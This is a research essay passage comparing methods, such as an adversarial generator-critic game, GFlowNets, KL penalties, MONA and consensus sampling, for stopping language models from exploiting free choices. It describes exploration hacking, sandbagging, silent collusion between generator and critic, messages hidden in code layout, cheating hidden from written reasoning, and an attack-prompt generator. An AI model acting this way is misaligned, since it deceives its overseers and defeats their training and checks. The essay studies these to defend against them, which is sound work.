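*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 samples per distribution. When each sample came from a separate request, as it would in the game, ten of the models failed a standard statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed on one. When a model wrote all 1,000 samples in a single reply, where it could see its earlier choices, the best model passed on only 40% of the distributions.

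The same failure appeared in ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues had models write medical multiple-choice questions and told them to spread the correct answer evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. The answer's position is the kind of free choice that the game concerns, and here an explicit instruction to randomise it had little effect.

Language models often fail to sample from probability distributions they can describe correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with odds of 70 to 30, and it chose the first option in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution in one reply, it got the odds right. A request for a random whole number from 1 to 100 produced 42 in 78% of calls.

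They also measured the error at four stages of training the OLMo-2 models, using total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4o is an old model, but Foster found similar faults in much newer ones.

Zhang and colleagues propose a way around the gap between what a model can describe and what it does. Their method, verbalized sampling, prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each. On a poem-writing task, they measured variety by how little the answers overlapped in meaning. The score fell from 20.8% after fine-tuning to 10.8% after preference training with ordinary prompts, but stayed near 30% with verbalized sampling. The base model scored 45.4%.

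Prompting a model to state probabilities may add little to prompting it for a list of answers. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o reached 89.8% coverage on simple questions with up to 50 answers when prompted for all the answers, and 84.3% when prompted for probabilities too. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), the model instead receives a candidate drawn from a known distribution and decides whether to accept it, so part of the randomness comes from outside the model.

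A developer could have the generator list its options, use an ordinary program to pick one at random, and have the generator write that version. The program would have to pick after the critic had committed to its classifier. But a generator with a side objective could leave options off the list. If eight packages were suitable, it might list only the weak one and two unattractive ones. Outside randomness fixes an honest generator's poor sampling, but the critic still has to find the options a dishonest one omits.

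### When a player holds back

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. A model that understands this could avoid certain answers in training so that they aren't reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Pfau and Irving note that a critic adds a new version of the problem, since the generator and critic might collude if they share misaligned goals.

In the example with eight software packages, an honest critic would eventually ask for one of the seven sound ones and beat a generator that always used the weak one. A critic that shared the generator's aim could ask only about layout, such as whether the program has one line or several. The generator would learn to alternate between layouts and win half the rounds, so the contest would look balanced in the records. The two models could do this without exchanging messages, particularly if they were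 copies of one network, as in the self-play system that Liu and colleagues trained.

The zero-sum rewards favour a critic that breaks this arrangement, but training can reinforce that behaviour only if the critic tries a prompt about packages. If the probability of it doing so is one in ten million per round, there is a 90% chance that it will never try one in a million rounds. UK AISI makes the same point about debate, where a debater might know a counterargument and not use it. Training can therefore lead to harm even when every strategy that earns the highest reward is safe.

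Jang, Falck and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. Some of the models kept underperforming on those tasks throughout, while performing as well or better on others. A model that was only following an instruction to underperform on one coding benchmark recovered within 100 training steps. Underperformance was harder to sustain when rewards had finer gradations, because answers passed different numbers of tests and training could favor the better ones. A game scored only as a win or a loss lacks this advantage, though a developer could score each answer against several prompts at once.

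A separate language model that read only their final answers could reliably tell these models from smaller ones that really were incapable. Adding small random changes to the trained weights also helped expose them, because it briefly raised their scores on tasks where they were holding back, while their scores on ordinary versions of the tasks fell.

Fine-tuning on good solutions worked even better. On coding tasks, it restored the hidden ability in about 80 steps for a weakly resistant model and 100 for a strongly resistant one, on which reinforcement learning had failed. The solutions came from a smaller model in the same family. In another setting, ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. Fine-tuning works because it trains the model on examples of the right behaviour, so the model doesn't have to produce that behaviour first.

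These results probably make the problem look easier to solve than it would be in practice. The models wrote openly in their private reasoning about underperforming, and they had learned to underperform through narrow training, which produces habits that are relatively easy to disrupt. The experiments also used only one family of models and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

Current commercial models seem able to reason this way but not very inclined to. Exploration hacking was rare when Jang, Falck and colleagues told models only that they were in training. When 12 models instead had to find facts about their training in files, a judge model estimated the rate at 17.9% with the least information and 23.3% with the most. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did less on safety research without saying so, which shows that such underperformance can also arise in ordinary training, though doubts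 about the work were the most likely reason.

The natural remedy in this game is to fine-tune the critic on prompts written by a weaker model that the developer trusts. The trusted model could also choose the prompt in, say, 1% of rounds. It would have to write the rival answer in those rounds too, because a colluding critic could lose on purpose by writing a bad one. This limits the protection to tasks that the trusted model can do nearly as well as the generator.

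### Training one player further

Freezing one player and training the other against it can expose a frozen player that was holding back, and can also check a generator's probabilities. UK AISI suggests this method as a test for exploration hacking. If the frozen player's reward does not fall much during this training, that is evidence that it was not holding back.

With eight packages, the colluding generator wins 50% of rounds against prompts about layout. When an independent critic eventually asks for a different package, the frozen generator's win rate falls to zero. A frozen generator that used each package equally often would still win at least 12.5% of rounds against prompts that each ask for one package.

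The new critic should start from an unrelated model or be fine-tuned on trusted prompts first, which makes a clean result more convincing. If the old critic avoided prompts about packages and is only given more reinforcement learning, it could go on avoiding them, as the most resistant models in *Exploration Hacking* did on their own tasks, and the test would wrongly clear the generator. UK AISI also proposes estimating what a player should be able to find by taking the best of many attempts by a trusted model. If, on fresh rounds, the best of 64 trusted prompts beats the generator much more often than the critic does, the critic is missing something or avoiding it.

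A fall in the frozen player's reward shows that it has a weakness, but not whether it was holding back deliberately. Cycling or too little training would produce the same fall, so the developer would have to look at the prompts that caused it. Small weaknesses also take many rounds to detect. If a new critic can beat the generator every time on 1% of inputs and half the time on the rest, the generator's overall win rate falls from 50% to 49.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 78,000 rounds with the error rates used above, on top of the training needed to find the weakness.

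## Rival methods and how to compare them with the game

Running the game requires a developer to train a second large model, guard against collusion and run many rounds from which the models learn little. Several other methods also limit what a model can do with its free choices, and most need no opponent, so the game is worth the extra work only if it works better than those methods.

### Entropy bonuses and GFlowNets

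An entropy bonus is the simplest rival. It needs one model and one extra term in the reward, and at its optimum the generator gives equally good answers equally often, as in the basic game. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) aim for a similar spread by training a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, so programs with rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 would appear 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. At that optimum the reward fixes every probability, and *Unexploitable search* accepts that a model would have no room to hide information.

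The usual way of training a GFlowNet on language models runs into both of the problems that Pfau and Irving saw in entropy bonuses, an optimum that is out of reach and variation in things that don't matter. For each sampled answer y, it minimises

(ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y))²,

where π(y) is the model's probability for the answer, R(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. If the expression is zero for every possible answer, then π(y) = R(y)/Z, which is the intended distribution. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible program, so training has to learn an estimate of Z.

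The program with ten variable names and an optional input check has 2 × 10²⁰ versions that pass the tests and earn a reward of 1. Suppose the generator picks names uniformly at random but always skips the check. It then writes each of 10²⁰ versions with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the estimate of Z settles at 10²⁰, half the true value, the expression is zero for every answer the generator writes. Training then leaves the generator unchanged, although every program it writes has the weakness of a missing check.

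Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame the estimate of Z for much of the instability of this training and remove it by comparing answers in pairs. Their loss for a pair is

[ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − ln(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]².

They prove that this has the same optimum, provided the model gives every answer some probability. Language models do, but the probability can be tiny. In the example, the average loss is 0.87 if the generator includes the check in 10% of its programs, 0.10 at 0.1%, and 0.0004 at one in a million. The correction therefore weakens as the generator omits the check more often. A critic in the narrowed game could ask for the check explicitly and write the missing version itself.

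Kwon and colleagues used their method to train a model that writes prompts meant to draw harmful replies from another model. It found 134 distinct attacks, against 17 for an ordinary GFlowNet, and 92% of its attacks succeeded. Because scores are noisy, they also skip pairs whose rewards are close together. That suits the search for attacks, but pairs of answers with nearly equal rewards are the ones that matter in exploitable search. Training could still balance such answers indirectly, by comparing each with a third whose reward is clearly different.

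Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *FlowRL*) applied the GFlowNet objective to long mathematical reasoning. They found that the original loss became unstable on answers of up to 8,000 tokens because ln π(y) is a sum over every token, so they divided that sum by the length of the answer. They also argue that an ordinary entropy bonus has little influence on answers that long. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models of two sizes.

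| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| PPO (another standard algorithm) | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did worse than GRPO and PPO on one of the six, the AMC 2023 competition, at both sizes. A language model scored the variety of the solutions and gave FlowRL nearly twice the score of PPO, the next best. So an approximate GFlowNet can train a fairly large model and improve its answers, and the complaint about the optimum is weaker in practice.

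We can learn little about side objectives from these results, however, because FlowRL multiplies the reward by the answer's probability under the model before training. Even perfect training would therefore preserve the earlier model's preferences among equally good answers of equal length, as a KL penalty does. Kwon and colleagues warn that such a reference term distorts a GFlowNet's target. Removing the term would restore the even spread but also remove the pressure to keep writing normal text.

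### A penalty for departing from human continuations

A better reference would avoid this problem. In the comments on *Unexploitable search*, Greenblatt proposed the behaviour of a human, and he considers this more promising than the game. His method has four steps:

1. The generator writes part of an answer.
2. A human continues the answer from that point, as effectively and safely as possible.
3. A separate model, the imitator, learns to predict these continuations.
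4. Training adds a KL penalty that grows as the generator's probabilities depart from the imitator's.

The imitator might itself be scheming, so the humans have to continue text that a model wrote. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* explains the risk. An imitator that learned only from complete human answers would see only human text during training. In use, it would read a generator's text, and it could recognise small mistakes no human makes and conclude that its training was over. It could then give harmful continuations a high probability, and the penalty would pull the generator towards them.

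The remedy is to cut a model's answer into chunks, each too short to reveal its origin, and have a human write the next chunk after each prefix. The write-up suggests chunks of about 200 words for imitating humans directly, at less than ten times the cost of full human answers, but much shorter chunks would probably be needed for text from a generator trained by reinforcement learning, which is easier to recognise. For 500 answers of 1,000 words each, 200-word chunks require 2,500 human continuations. Chunks of 20 words require 25,000, and for each one someone has to read a partial answer and work out how to continue it. The write-up describes the technique as close to DAgger, an established method in imitation learning.

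The KL penalty works best against flaws that humans rarely introduce. If humans would insert a certain weakness in one program in 1,000, a generator that always inserts it has a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, from the human distribution. The visible reward is the same for all free choices, so even a small penalty is enough in principle to break the tie. The penalty is weak when the flaw is a common human habit. If humans use a weak package 30% of the time, always using it adds only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, to the divergence.

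This also shows when the human reference is safer than the game. Suppose there are eight suitable packages and one is weak. A generator at the game's equilibrium uses each package 12.5% of the time. If humans use the weak one 0.1% of the time, imitating them is far safer, but if they use it 30% of the time because it is popular, the game is safer. Greenblatt's objection that a critic can push the generator toward harm doesn't apply to the human reference, because nothing rewards the generator for covering options that careful people avoid.

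Pfau first objected that the penalty acts on tokens and so shares the faults of an entropy bonus. Greenblatt answered that the game has these faults at least as much. He also rejected an ordinary base model as the reference, since it might be scheming or be much less capable than humans. After reading the write-up, Pfau withdrew the first objection and raised two others: the method stops working well once the generator is better than humans, and it needs fresh human data throughout training. Pfau wants to use the game on AI research by systems at or above human level, and did not want to assume either capable humans or cheap access to them. If both were available, Pfau could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method.

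Human ability limits the method because a penalty large enough to discourage flaws can also discourage answers better than any human would write. Suppose a generator writes such an answer, and its probabilities depart from the imitator's by 0.05 per token over 1,000 tokens, a total of 50. If the penalty's weight is 0.01, the answer loses 0.5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and training would probably discourage it. A weight of 0.001 cuts the loss to 0.05, but then a flaw with an unweighted penalty of 6.9 lowers the reward by only 0.007. That is much smaller than a reward model's random errors, although it always pushes in the same direction. The write-up offers a partial solution, in which humans use an imitator to help them write better answers and then train the next imitator on those, but each round slightly raises the rate of deliberate failures.

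Other work on KL penalties gives more reasons for caution:

- **Gaps in the imitator.** *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) argues that an agent held close to an imitator can exploit behaviour that the imitator fails to rule out. An imitator trained on limited data has to leave some probability on things the humans would never do.
- **Extreme errors in the reward.** *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not vanishingly rare. Suppose the reference gives an answer once in a million times and the reward overrates it by 10,000. A generator that gives it 1% of the time gains 100 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.08. The reward models tested there appeared to have light-tailed errors, and a reward capped at 1, as in Pfau and Irving's definition, cannot have errors of that size.
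- **Reasoning that hides the behaviour.** Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, reported in June 2026 on open models that learned to cheat on coding tests despite instructions not to. The models cheated with or without a KL penalty, but with it their written reasoning mentioned the cheating less often. Reasoning about cheating is unlikely under the reference model, so it costs more than the cheating code itself. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the mismatch.

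### Making a hash choose

The hash constraint described earlier would take the choice away from the model altogether, but the number of attempts needed to find an answer that fits doubles with every bit. At 1,000 tokens per attempt, a 10-bit constraint takes about a million tokens per request, a 20-bit one a billion, and a 40-bit one 10¹⁵. Pfau and Irving think real tasks could need 1,000 bits or more, which would take at least about 10³⁰¹ attempts, and they know of no efficient shortcut. If the constraint is short enough to be practical, the model can still reword its preferred answer until the hash fits.

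The idea works if the constraint applies to the choice that matters. With eight packages, a developer could draw one at random for each request and accept only programs that use it. The weak package would then appear in 12.5% of programs, as in the game, without a critic or unstable training. However, the developer has to identify that choice in advance, which AISI treats as an open problem. A model that preferred the weak package could also underperform on purpose whenever the developer drew a different one. AISI also suggests proving that a system makes no use of its free choices.

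### Short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit planning instead of choice. Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows, so an early action that prepares a later trick gets reinforced. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, reinforces each action only by

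r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base that estimate on what actually happened afterwards, because that would bring the later reward back in. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the current state and its current rewards, but none to influence later ones. It could still try to mislead the overseer.

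In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, earned a reward if the tests were correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the experimenters had held back. Across ten runs of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

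*Unexploitable search* says in a footnote that its problem overlaps with MONA's, but that it uses randomness whereas MONA uses short-sighted rewards. The overlap is probably small for separate requests. A developer who trains on unrelated requests already rewards each answer separately, so training gives the model no reason to coordinate them. A side objective that spans many requests has to come from somewhere else, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that a model pursues for reasons other than its training reward. MONA also doesn't prevent undesired single actions that score well.

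MONA is more useful within a long task. Suppose an agent picks a software package at step 1 and exploits its weakness at step 40 to pass a test. MONA stops the success at step 40 from reinforcing the choice at step 1. But if the agent already prefers the weak package and the overseer rates every choice equally, MONA does not correct that preference. It could also reduce performance, because the agent learns only plans the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and present it as preparation for much stronger ones.

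### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, don't train anything. They combine k existing models, of which at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. For each request, their algorithm does the following up to R times:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an answer.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
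3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If the method accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. It is unlikely to accept an answer that only one model would write, since that model might be the malicious one.

The table shows three models choosing among four programs that all pass the tests. Two of the models are safe, and the third always gives the weak program.

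| Program | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 0% | 15% |
| C | 29% | 29% | 0% | 14.5% |
| D (weak) | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The last column adds up to 45.5%, the chance that a round produces an answer. With R = 5, the algorithm abstains about 5% of the time and returns the weak program about 2% of the time, compared with 34% for picking a model at random.

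Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, here 5 × 1%, or 5%. This holds for every request and every definition of "unsafe", whatever the other models do. They also show that an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or 2.6 bits when R = 5. This limit barely restricts a choice among eight packages, which can carry only 3 bits, but it severely restricts a long program that could hide thousands. The leak adds up over repeated requests, so 1,000 answers could carry about 2,600 bits. Pfau and Irving's narrowed game has no comparable guarantee against hidden messages.

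The method's weak point is that even harmless models often give the same text very different probabilities. Suppose two safe models write the same program, which has ten variable names with two options each. Model 1 picks the first option 80% of the time, and model 2 picks the second 80% of the time. With s = 1, a round produces an answer only 3.9% of the time, and the algorithm abstains on 82% of requests when R = 5. Getting abstention down to 5% takes R = 75, which raises the limit on risk from five times the safe models' level to 75 times. With 20 such names, a round succeeds 0.3% of the time. Trivial differences like these undermine this method much as they undermine an entropy bonus. Kalai and colleagues call the small overlap a crucial limitation and leave ways of increasing it mostly to future work.

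When models reason before they answer, the probability of the final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can compute exactly. Counting the reasoning as part of the answer avoids the sum but makes the overlap much smaller. The method also needs several models of similar ability, and the combination keeps any flaw they all share.

### An experiment that could separate them

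In August 2025, UK AISI asked for a comparison of GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity games. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published that comparison or a test of Pfau and Irving's game.

A suitable starting point is a test that Pfau described in the comments. A developer fine-tunes a model on code with vulnerabilities until it writes such code itself, then trains it on the game. Pfau would be fairly confident in the method if the number of steps needed to return the rate of vulnerabilities to its original level grew linearly with the number of bad examples. To check this, the developer would repeat the test with, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 bad examples and count the steps to recovery each time. If recovery takes 200 steps after 500 examples, it should take 1,600 steps after 4,000 examples if growth is linear, and 12,800 if it is quadratic.

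A habit deliberately trained into a model may fade under almost any further training. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on good demonstrations usually removed the bad performance, even on tasks somewhat different from those demonstrated, and reinforcement learning removed it with a reasonable amount of data. The write-up of Greenblatt's ideas adds that one to four demonstrations were mostly enough when answers were around 100 tokens long. A quick recovery under the game would therefore prove little without comparison runs that leave the game out.

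| Treatment of the model | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| No further training | Whether the habit persists by itself |
| Reinforcement learning on the visible reward alone | Whether the habit fades without an opponent |
| Fine-tuning on clean human programs | What the human data achieves without a penalty |
| Entropy bonus | Whether the model varies only names and layout |
| GFlowNet objective without a reference model | Whether spreading by reward is enough |
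| KL penalty towards an imitator of human continuations | Whether Greenblatt's method does better |
| Random choice of package for each request | What a developer gains by naming the choice in advance |
| The game, with a critic that picks random prompts | Whether the critic has to learn |
| The game, with a learning critic | The full proposal |
| The game, starting from a model with no planted habit | Whether the game makes a clean model worse |

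The comparison should also include consensus sampling, with the planted model beside two others, though it has no training steps to count because it is a way of answering requests. MONA needs a separate version of the task with at least two steps, such as choosing a package and then building on it. Every trained model should get the same total computing budget, and the experimenters should report how many words of human writing each method used. Given what Golechha and colleagues found, the KL penalty should cover only the final code. The experimenters should also check whether the written reasoning still matches the code.

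The flawed and clean versions have to earn the same visible reward, or reinforcement learning on that reward would remove the flaw and the experiment would test something else. This is easy to arrange in tasks with eight interchangeable packages, because a program can run the tests and detect which package an answer uses. Before training, the experimenters should score matched pairs of flawed and clean programs and discard tasks where the averages differ. After training, they should compare only models whose visible reward on fresh tasks is within a fixed margin, say 0.01, of the model that had ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise a method could look safe because it made the model write worse code.

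A red team should choose which habits to plant and keep them secret from everyone who runs the defences. Some habits should be easy to describe in a short prompt, such as using a particular package. Others should be hard to describe, such as hiding a code in the layout, or should appear only in response to requests from banks. The narrowed game depends on short prompts that can describe every harmful property, so it ought to do well on the easily described habits and badly on a hidden code. If its results were the same for both, that would cast doubt on the explanation for the game's success. The red team should also train some models to resist retraining, because Redwood Research doubts that its password-locked models understood that they were underperforming.

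Pfau's criterion is a return to the original rate, but the game's theory predicts a different final rate. Suppose the original model used the weak package in 3% of programs, and fine-tuning raised this to 90%. At equilibrium the game brings it down to 12.5%, and further training should not take it lower. If the habit is skipping the input check and the critic can also ask for programs without the check, the theory allows a rate far above the original one. The experimenters should record the original and equilibrium rates beforehand and report how close each method comes to each rate. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 4%, at 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 1,140 programs from each model. Each method also needs several runs, because adversarial training varies a lot between runs, as it did for Michel and colleagues.

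**Exploitability.** For small games, *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) computes exploitability directly from a table of payoffs and uses one minus the result as a training reward. Nobody can write out such a table for programs, so the experimenters have to estimate the generator's side of it by training a new critic against the frozen generator, as described earlier. They record

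gap = v − w,

where v is the value of the game and w is the generator's win rate against the new critic. With eight packages v is 12.5%. A generator that uses the weak package 65% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time has a gap of 7.5 points, and a uniform one has a gap of zero. They can do this for every method in the table, whether or not its training involved a critic.

A trained critic can only give a lower limit on how much a critic could win, since a better one might win more. Foster shows that the uncertainty can be large even in matching pennies. An opponent trained on half of GPT-6 Luna's replies gained only 3.7% when the model had a random-number tool, but the confidence limits for an opponent given the model's exact probabilities ran from 0 to 18.5%. The experimenters should therefore split the answers in the same way, report the confidence limits, and add a second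 critic that is told about the planted habit, to measure how much the first one missed.

Comparisons also need to report harm and exploitability separately, because the two can rank models in opposite orders. A generator that used the seven sound packages equally and never used the weak one would do no harm, yet its exploitability gap would be 12.5 points, the largest possible. The KL penalty might well produce such a generator if careful people avoid the weak package. The game would then do better on exploitability but worse on harm, which is the measure users care about. Tasks where people don't know the package is weak, and so have no reason to avoid it, are more informative.
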